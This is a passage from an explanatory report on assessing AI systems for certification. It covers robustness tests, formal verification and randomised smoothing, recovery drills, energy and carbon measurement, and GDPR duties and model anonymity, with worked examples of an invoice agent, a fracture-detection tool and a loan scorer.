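| Same result again | In five runs on each of 400 randomly drawn invoices, the agent was right every time on 93% and wrong every time on 2% | Same model version, instructions, tools, temperature and precision |
| Confidence | The agent reported at least 95% confidence on 80% of the invoices, and 99% of those entries were right | The same settings and a similar mix of invoices |
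| Confidence, with a guarantee | On average, at least 90% of the sets contain the right account, and a set has 1.4 accounts | The same, with a new calibration after any change |
| Kind of task | The agent gets at most 2% of ordinary invoices wrong; the certificate excludes credit notes | Written definitions of both kinds, fixed before the test |

None of these claims is a promise about a particular invoice, and none protects the bank against a change that nobody reports. Pan and colleagues want suppliers to document every change to a model, prompt or tool and retest the parts it affects, but a supplier that rents its model may not know that the model's owner has lowered the precision. The certifier can require the supplier to rerun a few hundred known invoices every week and withdraw the claims if the results shift.

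## Testing resilience: disturbances, mathematical guarantees and recovery

A fracture tool that does well on ordinary X-rays may still fail when a patient moves or its server goes down. An assessor can gather four kinds of evidence about such problems. Tests with realistic disturbances cover only the disturbances that the testers chose. A worst-case search looks for a disturbance that the tool cannot handle. A mathematical guarantee rules out every failure within a limited range of changes. Drills show whether the hospital can keep working when the tool fails, and how soon the tool is back.

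### Realistic disturbances

The list of disturbances should come from the operating conditions, because a supplier with a free choice would test the ones its tool already handles. Forster and colleagues divide the possible inputs into regular cases with small, expected disturbances, robustness cases with larger ones, and out-of-domain cases, which the operating conditions exclude. For the fracture tool, the division might look like this:

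| | Regular | Robustness | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the limb | Turned by up to 5° | Turned by 5° to 20° | A different body part |
| Sharpness | Patient kept still | Patient moved a little | Too blurred for a radiologist to read |
| Objects in the image | None | A ring or a plaster cast | A metal plate that hides the bone |
| Required result | Misses at most 1% of fractures | Misses at most 2% | Declines to give a reading |

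The assessor then compares the tool's results with and without each disturbance. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under disturbance by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. This ratio can make a serious loss look small. If movement raises the miss rate from 1% to 5%, the hospital misses five times as many fractures, but the ratio is still 0.96 because the tool finds 95 fractures in 100 instead of 99.

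A small drop can also hide many changed answers. Suppose blur makes the tool miss eight fractures that it found before and find six that it missed before. The total falls by only two, but 14 answers have changed, so the tool may be close to guessing on those images. The assessor should publish both miss rates and the number of changed answers, and repeat the test at several strengths:

| Blur | Share of X-rays | Fractures missed |
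|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.5% |
| Slight | 12% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 6% | 0.9% |
| Strong | 2% | 4% |

If fractures are equally common in all four groups, the tool misses about 0.6% of them overall and meets a 1% pass mark. But a fracture in a strongly blurred X-ray is eight times as likely to go unnoticed as one in a sharp image. The hospital could deal with this by repeating strongly blurred X-rays.

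Like other simulated cases, artificially blurred X-rays may be easier for the AI system than real ones, so the assessor should include some X-rays that were blurred because the patient moved. Good performance on blurred X-rays is weak evidence of good performance under other disturbances, such as a plaster cast.

### Searching for the worst case

Ordinary disturbances rarely hit a model's weakest point. A search program looks for it deliberately, by trying to find a small change that makes the model give a wrong answer. This matters most where somebody gains from fooling the system, as at a border gate with face recognition. (Attacks that extract personal data need different tests.)

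One example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a search that finds none may simply have been poor. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) show how much searches differ in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In one set of 45 tasks, on networks that recognise road signs, the winning program found changes that fooled the network in 36 tasks, the runner-up in 22, and the third-placed program in only one, so a supplier who had used only the third would have missed nearly all of these weaknesses.

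Another set contained weaknesses that its designers had hidden from standard searches. The winner found 45 of them, while a basic program using a standard search found none. These tasks were artificial, and weaknesses in ordinary networks are probably easier to find. But assessors can use this idea to check a search, as they would an attack campaign, by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the model and counting how many the search finds.

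The certificate should also state how long the search ran and what the searchers could see. Searchers who can inspect the model's internal numbers have a much better chance of finding a failure than those who can only submit images and read the answers.

### Proving that no small change matters

Formal verification replaces the search with a proof. The 2026 paper *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the usual definition, in which a verifier receives a network, a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and must show that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output. For an X-ray with a fracture, the unsafe output is "no fracture", and the region might contain every image in which each pixel is at most one brightness step (out of 255) lighter or darker than the original. An image with a million pixels has about 3¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such variants, too many to test individually.

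Verifiers therefore calculate with ranges. Suppose one part of a network computes 2*x*, another computes *x*, and the final score is 2*x* − *x* + 0.6. The input *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, and a negative score would be an error. The true score is never below 0.6. A program that treats the two parts separately combines the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second:

0 − 1 + 0.6 = −0.4.

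It can't rule out an error this way. If it splits the range of *x* in half and repeats the calculation for each half, the lower limits are 0 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 and 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6. Both are positive, so the proof is complete.

Real networks can need an enormous number of splits. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Programs therefore often stop without an answer on large networks, but any proof they report should be correct.

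### How large a network the programs can verify

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers set during training. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 claims about it. Some claims allowed changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. The network is far larger than the few thousand neurons that Levy and Perl gave as the practical limit, but each proof covers only small changes to one image.

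The type of network matters as much as its size. Two of the networks were small vision transformers, which are related in design to language models. They had at most 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 claims about them when given 100 seconds for each. The designers had already removed the easiest claims, so the share for randomly chosen images would be higher.

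Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. This set would rarely expose a false proof, because the designers had also removed most cases with a known error. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on other tasks. They also rejected one of the winner's answers. An assessor should therefore check important proofs with a second program. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require proofs that can be checked separately.

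Proofs are most useful for networks with few inputs, because the regions they cover can then be large enough to matter in practice. The competition included 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the flight situation, so a proof can cover a whole range of situations. Three programs settled all 186 claims about these networks, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

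Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually costs accuracy. These two networks from the competition have the same design and classify small photographs:

| Largest change to each pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct, with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 steps out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without looking inside the network, so it also works for large ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the method in its present form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). For the fracture tool, it works as follows:

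1. The software makes many copies of the X-ray and adds random noise to every pixel. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
2. The model gives an answer for each copy, and the most frequent answer becomes the result.
3. The software estimates *p*, the probability that a noisy copy gets this answer.
4. If *p* is above one half, the result cannot change as long as the change to the original X-ray is smaller than the certified radius *R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

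Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, it is about 1.28, so

*R* = 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The formula works because a change of size *d* shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies by *d*. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This probability stays above one half as long as *d* is less than *R*, so the original answer keeps its majority.

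To measure *d*, the assessor squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root, with brightness running from 0 to 1. By this measure, a radius of 0.64 is tiny for a large image. If every pixel in a million-pixel X-ray brightens by one step out of 255, the change is 1,000/255 ≈ 3.9, about six times the radius, although nobody would see the difference. Turning the X-ray slightly or using another machine would usually produce an even larger change, so the guarantee doesn't replace the disturbance tests.

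A radius of 0.64 also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a missed fracture can have the same radius. Each radius applies to a single X-ray, so the assessor needs a random sample to estimate how often future patients will get an answer that is both correct and guaranteed. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the hospital must run the model on many noisy copies of every X-ray.

More noise gives a larger radius only if the answers stay stable. If doubling *σ* to 1 hides thin fracture lines and *p* falls to 0.7, the radius shrinks to about 0.52. The number of copies also limits the radius, because the software can only estimate *p* from those copies. With *σ* = 0.5 and 1,000 copies that all get the same answer, the assessor can be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the radius is 1.91.

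### Failing safely and recovering

Since some failures will happen anyway, the assessor should cause a few on purpose. In fault injection, engineers switch off or corrupt one part of a system and record what follows. For the invoice agent, a drill might include these faults:

| Injected fault | Safe response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts database stops answering during an entry | The agent stops and marks the invoice as unfinished | Invoices entered twice or only in part after the restart |
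| The rented model is unavailable | New invoices go to staff | Time until staff receive the first one |
| A tool returns an impossible date | The agent asks again or hands over the invoice | Wrong dates that reach the accounts |
| Someone installs an old version of the agent | A routine check raises an alarm | Hours until someone notices |

Rabanser and colleagues inject faults such as timeouts and error messages, then compare the agent's accuracy under these faults with its normal accuracy. This shows whether the agent can work around a fault, for example by trying again. But accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that stops and asks for help from one that pays the wrong company, since both fail the task. The researchers therefore score harm separately and leave it out of the overall average, where a rare disaster would hardly show.

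A fallback must be obvious to the people who rely on it. If the fracture tool fails and the screen stays blank, a tired doctor might think the tool found no fracture. The screen should show a message that no reading is available.

Some failures come from unfamiliar inputs, meaning those outside the operating conditions, rather than from broken parts. A detector for such inputs needs its own test. Suppose it flags 95% of unfamiliar X-rays and 3% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 are unfamiliar, it flags 95 unfamiliar and 297 ordinary ones. It misses five unfamiliar X-rays, and about three in four of its warnings are false alarms, so staff may learn to ignore them. The assessor should report both error rates and how common unfamiliar X-rays are at the hospital.

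The time to restore service should include the time needed to clear the backlog. Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive each day, the agent can process 1,400 a day, and staff can process 200 a day while it is down. After a two-day failure, 1,600 invoices are waiting. The agent reduces the backlog by 400 a day, so the bank needs another four days to catch up. A supplier who reports a recovery time of two days has left out four of the six days of disruption.

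A few successful drills are also weak evidence about future recovery times. If all ten drills end within 30 minutes, the assessor can be 95% confident only that at least 74% of similar recoveries will be that quick, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The drills should include a night or a weekend, when the one engineer who knows the system may be unavailable.

### What practitioners want from a robustness audit

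An auditor has to judge whether all this evidence supports what the supplier claims. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements for such audits from 74 research papers and asked practitioners to rate the requirements. They invited 1,720 people found on GitHub and LinkedIn, and 128 gave usable answers.

Respondents agreed with the requirements in 81% of their ratings. The most popular, at 88%, was that audit tools and procedures should work with the system's existing infrastructure. Checks on data quality and written reports of risks and evidence followed closely. Even the least popular, involving people according to their exposure to failures, had 72% support.

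These ratings are poor evidence of priorities because nothing stopped respondents from agreeing with everything. More than half were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness. The literature search also required terms such as "interview" or "survey", so it probably missed many technical papers.

The written comments are more useful. Respondents wanted common terms and reporting rules, but not the same tests for every system. They wanted auditors to check whether a protective measure works, not just whether the supplier has one. Some warned against requiring a new assessment after every minor change. Two pointed out that the list neglected outside suppliers, so Owotogbe and colleagues added a 44th requirement. Under this requirement, auditors should identify the external models, data and services that a system depends on, assess what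 would happen if these failed or changed, and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion.

The international standard, ISO/IEC 24029, is narrower. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists its two parts as a 2021 overview of robustness assessment for neural networks and a 2023 methodology for formal methods. The second part can help a supplier plan a proof, but neither part prescribes how much disturbance a system must withstand, so the supplier must choose that limit. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites the first part as a European document too, but that part is a technical report and gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

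### Language models and agents

Mathematical guarantees are limited for text because no simple measure of distance separates harmless changes from important ones. An X-ray with slightly altered pixels still shows the same bone, but changing one word can reverse an instruction, as when "pay before Friday" becomes "pay after Friday". Two sentences with the same meaning, meanwhile, may share no words.

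Disturbance tests still work if someone checks that the input's meaning has stayed the same. Rabanser and colleagues reword instructions, reorder data fields and change date formats. The assessor also has to allow for variation between runs. If 10% of results change when the agent processes the same invoices again, and 12% change after rewording, that is little evidence that the wording matters.

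Proofs are possible for small parts of a language system. One competition task used two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, one of which detects questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The designers produced misspelt and reworded versions of each sentence, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results for each sentence. The verifier had to prove that every point in a box gets the same classification. The winner proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

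Neither result applies directly to real sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box, nor does it cover the language model that produced the numbers. Randomised smoothing has a similar problem if it adds noise to these numbers, because the radius then measures changes that users can't make directly.

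Recovery drills need no measure of distance, so they work as well for agents as for image models. The bank could let the agent enter 50 wrong invoices into a copy of its accounts and time how long staff take to notice, stop the agent and reverse the entries. For actions that nobody can undo, such as sending money abroad, the drill should test whether the agent waits for a person's approval, even when an invoice is marked urgent.

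## Measuring efficiency: speed, energy and cost for a stated task

Two invoice agents may do equally well in every test of accuracy, predictability and resilience and still differ greatly in what they use up. Efficiency is the amount of a resource that a system needs per unit of useful work. For the bank, the unit would be one invoice correctly entered in the accounts, and an assessor could measure five things:

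| Quantity | Measurement for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Response time | Seconds from receiving an invoice to finishing the entry, for a typical invoice and for the slowest 5% |
| Computing resources | Processor time and memory reserved |
| Energy | Watt-hours (Wh) of electricity; a 10-watt bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes |
| Emissions | Grams of carbon dioxide from generating the electricity and making the hardware |
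| Cost | The supplier's fees plus the staff time for checks and corrections |

Improving speed, energy use or cost can make one of the others worse. Tschand, Rajan and colleagues (2024) found in *MLPerf Power* that spreading a training job over more chips reduced training time but used more energy, partly because the chips had to exchange more data.

Energy and cost can also favour different products. Suppose one agent uses 1 Wh per invoice and gets 95% right, while another uses 0.5 Wh and gets 90% right. The second is more efficient even per correct invoice, at 0.56 Wh against 1.05 Wh. Over 1,000 invoices it saves half a kilowatt-hour, worth perhaps 15 cents. It also makes 50 more errors, which cost the bank €100 if each takes €2 of staff time to correct.

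Certification schemes do not treat efficiency consistently. Mattioli and colleagues include efficiency and sustainability among the attributes of trustworthiness, but Fraunhofer's six dimensions include neither. Scher and colleagues put energy use under environmental and societal impact and say this aspect is often overlooked. Know Center lists sustainability and economic viability for its seal but has no separate criterion for efficiency. These criteria are poor substitutes for efficiency because a wasteful system can still run on clean electricity and make a profit.

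### Why one system can have many efficiency figures

Energy use is much easier to measure than fairness because anyone with a power meter can do it. But a supplier can greatly change the reading by choosing the test conditions.

Batch size is probably the most important of these conditions. AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can handle many requests in one batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising the batch size from 1 request to 64 cut the energy per token (a word or piece of a word) by a factor of 43 to 47 on a single Nvidia H100 chip. A supplier that tests with full batches will publish a figure that a bank with its own server and few invoices can't reach. Large batches can also slow down each answer. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) therefore measures time and energy under many settings and recommends the one that uses the least energy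 within the user's time limit.

Energy use also depends on output length. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) describes the energy for a request as a fixed part plus a part that grows with each output token. Suppose the fixed part is 100 joules and each token adds 1 joule. A 100-token answer then takes 200 joules, or 2 per token, and a 1,000-token answer takes 1,100 joules, or 1.1 per token. The longer answer looks almost twice as efficient per token but uses five and a half times as much energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) points out that each token also raises the energy needed for later ones, so the energy added per token is not constant in practice. A certificate should therefore state the energy per finished task.

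Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, can use much more energy when their reasoning is turned on or set higher. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) describes a test of 40 open models on 1,000 prompts. A small version of DeepSeek's R1 used 50 Wh with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on. One of Microsoft's Phi 4 models went from about 18 Wh to 9,462 Wh. OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used 5,313 Wh on its low setting and 8,504 Wh on high.

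Metz and Bass give an average increase of 30 times, while a version of the story from the day before, Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), gives 100 times. Because the results are so uneven, the average depends heavily on the method of calculation. For the three models above, the average of the individual increases is about 227 times, but their combined energy use rises less than five times.

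The last large difference comes from which equipment is counted. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this and the computers around them used 0.06 Wh. Idle reserve machines and data-centre overhead, such as cooling, used about 0.02 Wh each. A narrower existing method gave a figure of 0.10 Wh for the same service.

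Two efficiency results are therefore comparable only if the certificates fix the same conditions:

- the task, the test cases and the accuracy that the system must reach
- the model version, its numerical precision and its reasoning setting
- the chips and the software that runs the model on them
- the number of simultaneous requests and the longest acceptable response time
- the length of the inputs, and any limit on the outputs
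- the equipment that counts, including idle machines and cooling
- the statistic, such as a mean or a median
- for emissions, the place and period of the electricity supply

Fixing too many test conditions can also mislead. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) describes a test in which every answer had to be exactly 256 tokens long, even if the model would have stopped earlier. This works well for comparing chips, but it is a poor way to choose between a concise model and a wordy one because it hides the difference in how much they write.

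### Metered power in the MLPerf benchmarks

Submitters to MLPerf, MLCommons' suite of speed benchmarks, can add power measurements to their results. For a server that runs a finished model, Tschand and colleagues describe this procedure:

1. The tester connects an approved power analyser, which measures the electricity for the whole machine.
2. A second computer, called the Director, synchronises its clock with the machine's and starts the analyser.
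3. A trial run shows the highest current and voltage, so that the tester can set the analyser to the most accurate range.
4. The machine runs a standard workload while the Director records the power. The results count only if the model reaches the benchmark's minimum accuracy.
5. If the workload takes less than 60 seconds, the machine repeats it until a minute has passed.
6. The tester divides the samples processed per second by the average power in watts, which gives samples per joule.

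For example, a machine that produces five answers a second at 500 watts produces 0.01 answers per joule, so each answer takes 100 joules, or about 0.03 Wh. A committee then reviews the submission.

This is the strongest of the three methods for comparing machines, because it combines a physical meter with a minimum accuracy. It is less useful for predicting an electricity bill, because it leaves out the efficiency of the data centre's building and measures only the energy used while the machine is working. Suppose the bank's own server draws 500 watts during two busy hours a day and 200 watts for the other 22. It uses 1 kWh while working and 4.4 kWh while idle, so the real energy per invoice is more than five times the measured figure. For large training clusters, where separate meters are impractical, submitters may use the machines' built-in sensors and estimate the power of the network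 switches.

### The AI Energy Score

The AI Energy Score, a project led by researchers at the AI companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, rates models instead of machines. It covers ten tasks, such as generating text and recognising objects in images:

1. The tester runs the model on 1,000 standard queries for the task, one at a time, on H100 chips.
2. Software reads the energy use of the GPUs from their own sensors.
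3. The tester repeats the run ten times and takes the average, in watt-hours per 1,000 queries.
4. The project compares the result with those of other models for the same task and awards one to five stars. For text generation, it compares only models of a similar size class.

Owners of closed models run the test themselves using the project's software package, upload the logs and attest to the results, so their scores are first-party measurements. The owners must also disclose the precision and compression settings.

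The watt-hour figure is more informative than the stars. The project recalculates the stars about every six months, so a model can lose one without changing. The project also describes the star rule in two ways, as five equal bands of energy use and as five equal groups of models. The difference matters because the highest energy use in one class on the project's leaderboard was 62 times the lowest. With five equal bands, a model in that class that used 13 times as much energy as the most efficient one would still get five stars.

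Models don't have to meet a minimum accuracy to be scored, either. The lowest figure in that class, 1.31 Wh per 1,000 queries, is for distilgpt2, a small model from 2019 that would be useless for most of the bank's work. And because the test uses a batch size of one, it will usually show far higher energy use per query than a busy commercial service would have.

### The carbon-intensity formula

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* converts energy into emissions. ISO and IEC adopted it as an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031, in *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification* (2024). The formula is

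SCI = ((*E* × *I*) + *M*) per *R*,

where *E* is the energy in kilowatt-hours, *I* the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the local electricity, *M* the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of the hardware, and *R* the unit of work.

The supplier decides which components to include, then chooses the unit *R*. For each component, it decides whether to measure or model the emissions. It calculates the components' scores, adds them up, and publishes the total with the boundary and the method.

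Suppose the invoice agent handles 1,000 requests with 2 kWh of electricity at 300 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, and its share of the hardware's emissions is 100 g:

(2 × 300) + 100 = 700 g, or 0.7 g per request.

To find *M*, the supplier spreads the hardware's emissions over its expected life. A server that caused 1,000 kg of emissions and lasts four years accounts for about 28.5 g per hour, so 100 g corresponds to three and a half hours' use of the whole machine.

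If the supplier moves the same agent to a region where generating electricity emits only 50 g per kWh, the total falls to (2 × 50) + 100 = 200 g, or 0.2 g per request. The move reduces emissions but does not make the agent more efficient, so a certificate should show *E*, *I* and *M* separately.

The value of *I* also depends on whether the supplier uses the grid's average emissions or its marginal emissions, meaning those of the power stations that respond to extra demand. The Green Software Foundation's text allows either. If the average is 300 g and the marginal figure is 600 g, the score in the first example is 0.7 g with the average and 1.3 g with the marginal figure.

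Suppliers can't lower the score by buying carbon offsets or signing contracts for green power, but companies' own figures often follow other rules. Google reports emissions of 0.03 g for its median prompt, which uses 0.24 Wh. That works out at 125 g per kWh and reflects the company's purchases of clean energy. At 300 g per kWh, the electricity alone would account for 0.072 g.

The foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes an extension for AI with two scores. The provider score covers developing and training the model, and the consumer score covers running it. A bank that sees only the consumer score can't tell how much training emitted. The formula also doesn't account for quality unless the supplier builds it into *R*. If 50 of the 1,000 requests end in a wrong entry, the agent emits 0.74 g per correct entry.

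### Recent figures and the EU's documentation duty

Published energy figures for chatbots have become more consistent, but they still cover different things. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka et al., 2025) estimates the energy large models use under realistic commercial conditions. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

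| Source | Energy per request | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh | Median Gemini text prompt in May 2025, including idle machines and cooling |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Estimated median for a typical query to a large model |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 3.91 Wh | The same for queries 15 times as long |
| Ostrovsky | About 0.6 Wh | A 100-word message to a free chatbot, including development |
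| AI Energy Score | 8.5 Wh | OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model on high reasoning, GPUs only, one request at a time |

None of these covers a model released in the second half of 2026. Outsiders also have trouble checking companies' figures, because companies don't publish direct measurements of their power use, as a researcher told Michigan Engineering (2026).

Median energy per query can be far below the average when a few queries use most of the energy. If 90% of queries use 0.31 Wh and 10% use 3.91 Wh, the median is 0.31 Wh but the average is 0.67 Wh, more than twice as much. Per-query figures are especially misleading for agents, which may call a model many times for one task. An invoice agent that makes 20 typical calls per invoice would use about 6 Wh, so the bank needs the supplier to quote energy per invoice, not 0.31 Wh per query.

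EU law requires less information about energy use than a certifier would need. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The provider must give this documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it. The Act doesn't cap energy consumption or require a figure for each request or task. Tschand and colleagues suggest that MLPerf's method could help providers meet the documentation duty. That seems right for measuring energy, but a benchmark result can't replace records of the energy used in training.

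### Compression can change the errors

Suppliers can save energy by compressing a model, most often by lowering its numerical precision, but this can make the model less accurate. In the MLPerf benchmark, submitters running the language model BERT can aim for 99% or 99.9% of the original model's accuracy. 8-bit integers were precise enough for the lower target but not the higher one, so submitters aiming for 99.9% first used 16-bit numbers. Their systems were only about half as energy-efficient as those aiming for 99%. Newer chips that support a more flexible 8-bit format raised that proportion to about 85%.

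A compressed agent can keep 99% of the original agent's accuracy and still make many more errors. Suppose the original invoice agent enters 9,500 of 10,000 invoices correctly. The compressed agent then needs only 9,405 correct entries to meet a 99% target, so errors may rise from 500 to 595, or by 19%. A 99.9% target would allow only about ten more errors.

As with the blurred X-rays, the new version can have a similar total even though many of its answers have changed, and staff who have learned where the old agent fails will then look for errors in the wrong places. An assessor should run both versions on the same cases and sort the changed answers by kind of document. The assessor should also recheck the confidence figures, since Doula and Mühlhäuser found that changes in temperature and precision could invalidate a guaranteed error rate.

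A supplier could report accuracy from its full model and energy use from a compressed version. Both numbers would be true, but they would describe different models. To prevent this, the certifier can calculate a checksum of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and print it beside both results along with the settings. If the supplier later compresses the model, neither result should apply to the new version without a retest.

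## Checking data protection: legal duties, leakage tests and privacy guarantees

The loan scorer was trained on the records of past borrowers. A data protection assessor has to find out whether the supplier was allowed to use those records, and whether anyone could extract information about the borrowers from the model. The assessor relies mainly on documents to check that the use was lawful, and attacks the model to look for leaks.

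In the EU, the legal duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Most of them fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, has fewer. For the training of the loan scorer, the work might divide like this:

| Question | Evidence on paper | What the assessor can try |
|---|---|---|
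| Legal basis | The supplier's reasons for relying on consent, a contract or a legitimate interest | Nothing, since lawful and unlawful data can produce the same model |
| Purpose | A description of what the model is for, written before training | Compare it with what the product now does |
| Retention | The date by which the supplier deletes the loan records | Search storage and backups for older records |
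| People's rights | A procedure for requests to see, correct or delete data | Send a request as a test customer and time the reply |
| Leakage | A list of protective measures | Attack the model and count the successes |

Checking the legal basis takes the most judgement. Companies that train AI on material from the internet often rely on a legitimate interest. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) is a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities. Under it, companies must show that the interest is legitimate, that they need the personal data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. The draft also recommends leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping, which an auditor can check against the list of sites collected.

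Sensitive data, such as health records, need an additional exception. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, it needs an exception to use any of the collection lawfully, even if only one item is sensitive. The developer of the fracture tool needs such an exception for every X-ray.

### Certification under the GDPR

Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR let an outside body certify that a controller or processor meets these duties. The certificate covers a processing operation, such as a bank's scoring of loan applications, not a product or a company. Training the scoring model is a separate operation, so the certificate does not necessarily cover it.

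Before anyone can issue GDPR certificates, national data protection authorities must approve the criteria for national schemes, and the EDPB must approve those for a European Data Protection Seal. According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), certification bodies must hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products, processes and services. Certifiers of AI management systems work under a different standard, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not count as GDPR certification.

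The GDPR's *Article 42 Certification* limits certificates to three years, but holders can renew them if they still meet the requirements. It also requires applicants to give the certifier all the information and access it needs.

Europrivacy is one of the schemes with a European seal. The EDPB approved version 82 of the scheme's criteria, which replaces a 2022 version, in *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026). Auditors check the legal basis of each operation, people's rights, contracts with processors, security and the handling of data breaches. Applicants must appoint a data protection officer even where the law does not require one, and must assess risks with a method others could repeat.

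Europrivacy covers many kinds of processing. When the Board approved its criteria in 2022, it left out the scheme's extra checks for particular sectors and technologies, and the scheme's owner has since dropped them from the documents. A bank should therefore not assume that a Europrivacy auditor has attacked the model to look for leaks. The Board also approves the criteria but not the methods for checking them, so one certification body may test more thoroughly than another.

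The version of the criteria also matters, because certifiers can finish current cases under the 2022 version until the end of 2026, and some of the resulting certificates will run until the end of 2029. Certification under any version does not reduce the holder's legal responsibility. An authority can investigate and fine a bank for a certified operation as it could for any other.

### When a trained model is personal data

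The GDPR applies to storing, selling and running a model that contains personal data. It does not apply to an anonymous model itself, but it still covers the details that the bank enters about each new applicant.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) does not accept, as a general rule, developers' argument that a model is only a collection of numbers, because those numbers can retain information about people that others can extract. A model trained to imitate one person's voice can never be anonymous. Other models must be assessed case by case. They count as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and that such data would appear in its answers, whether or not the user was looking for them.

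This must hold for every person in the training set. The assessor has to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. A model that only employees can use may therefore need less testing than one that anybody can download. Filtering the model's answers does not protect against someone who has the model file.

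If the scorer contains personal data, the bank, as its buyer, should also check whether the supplier developed it lawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. If the supplier trained the model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the bank's use of it. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity, but if the documents do not support the claim, an authority may conclude that the supplier has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

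In a later ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with information that one organisation could link to people and another perhaps could not. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) dates the ruling to 4 September 2025. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that takes account of the ruling, accept that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. Applied to models, this could mean that the scorer is personal data for the supplier, which still has the loan records, but not for a bank that has only the model. A firm that runs the model on the supplier's behalf would have to treat it as the supplier does.

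The draft is about data in general, but one of its tests suits models well. If someone infers a fact about a borrower from the anonymised data, the assessor removes that borrower's record from the original data, repeats the anonymisation and tries the inference again. If the inference works equally well, it came from general patterns and does not count against anonymity. A bank's prediction from old loan data that a new applicant will default does not count either, because the applicant was never in the data. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

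The GDPR may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing its definition of personal data, in a package separate from the AI Act amendment. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

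The member states also want to make it easier to rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI. According to *AI* (2026), a critique of the plan by the Austrian privacy group noyb, companies would generally be presumed to have an interest that outweighs people's rights, though people could still object. If that becomes law, auditors will have less to check when they assess the legal basis, but the change won't affect how much data models leak.

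### Testing whether a model reveals its training data

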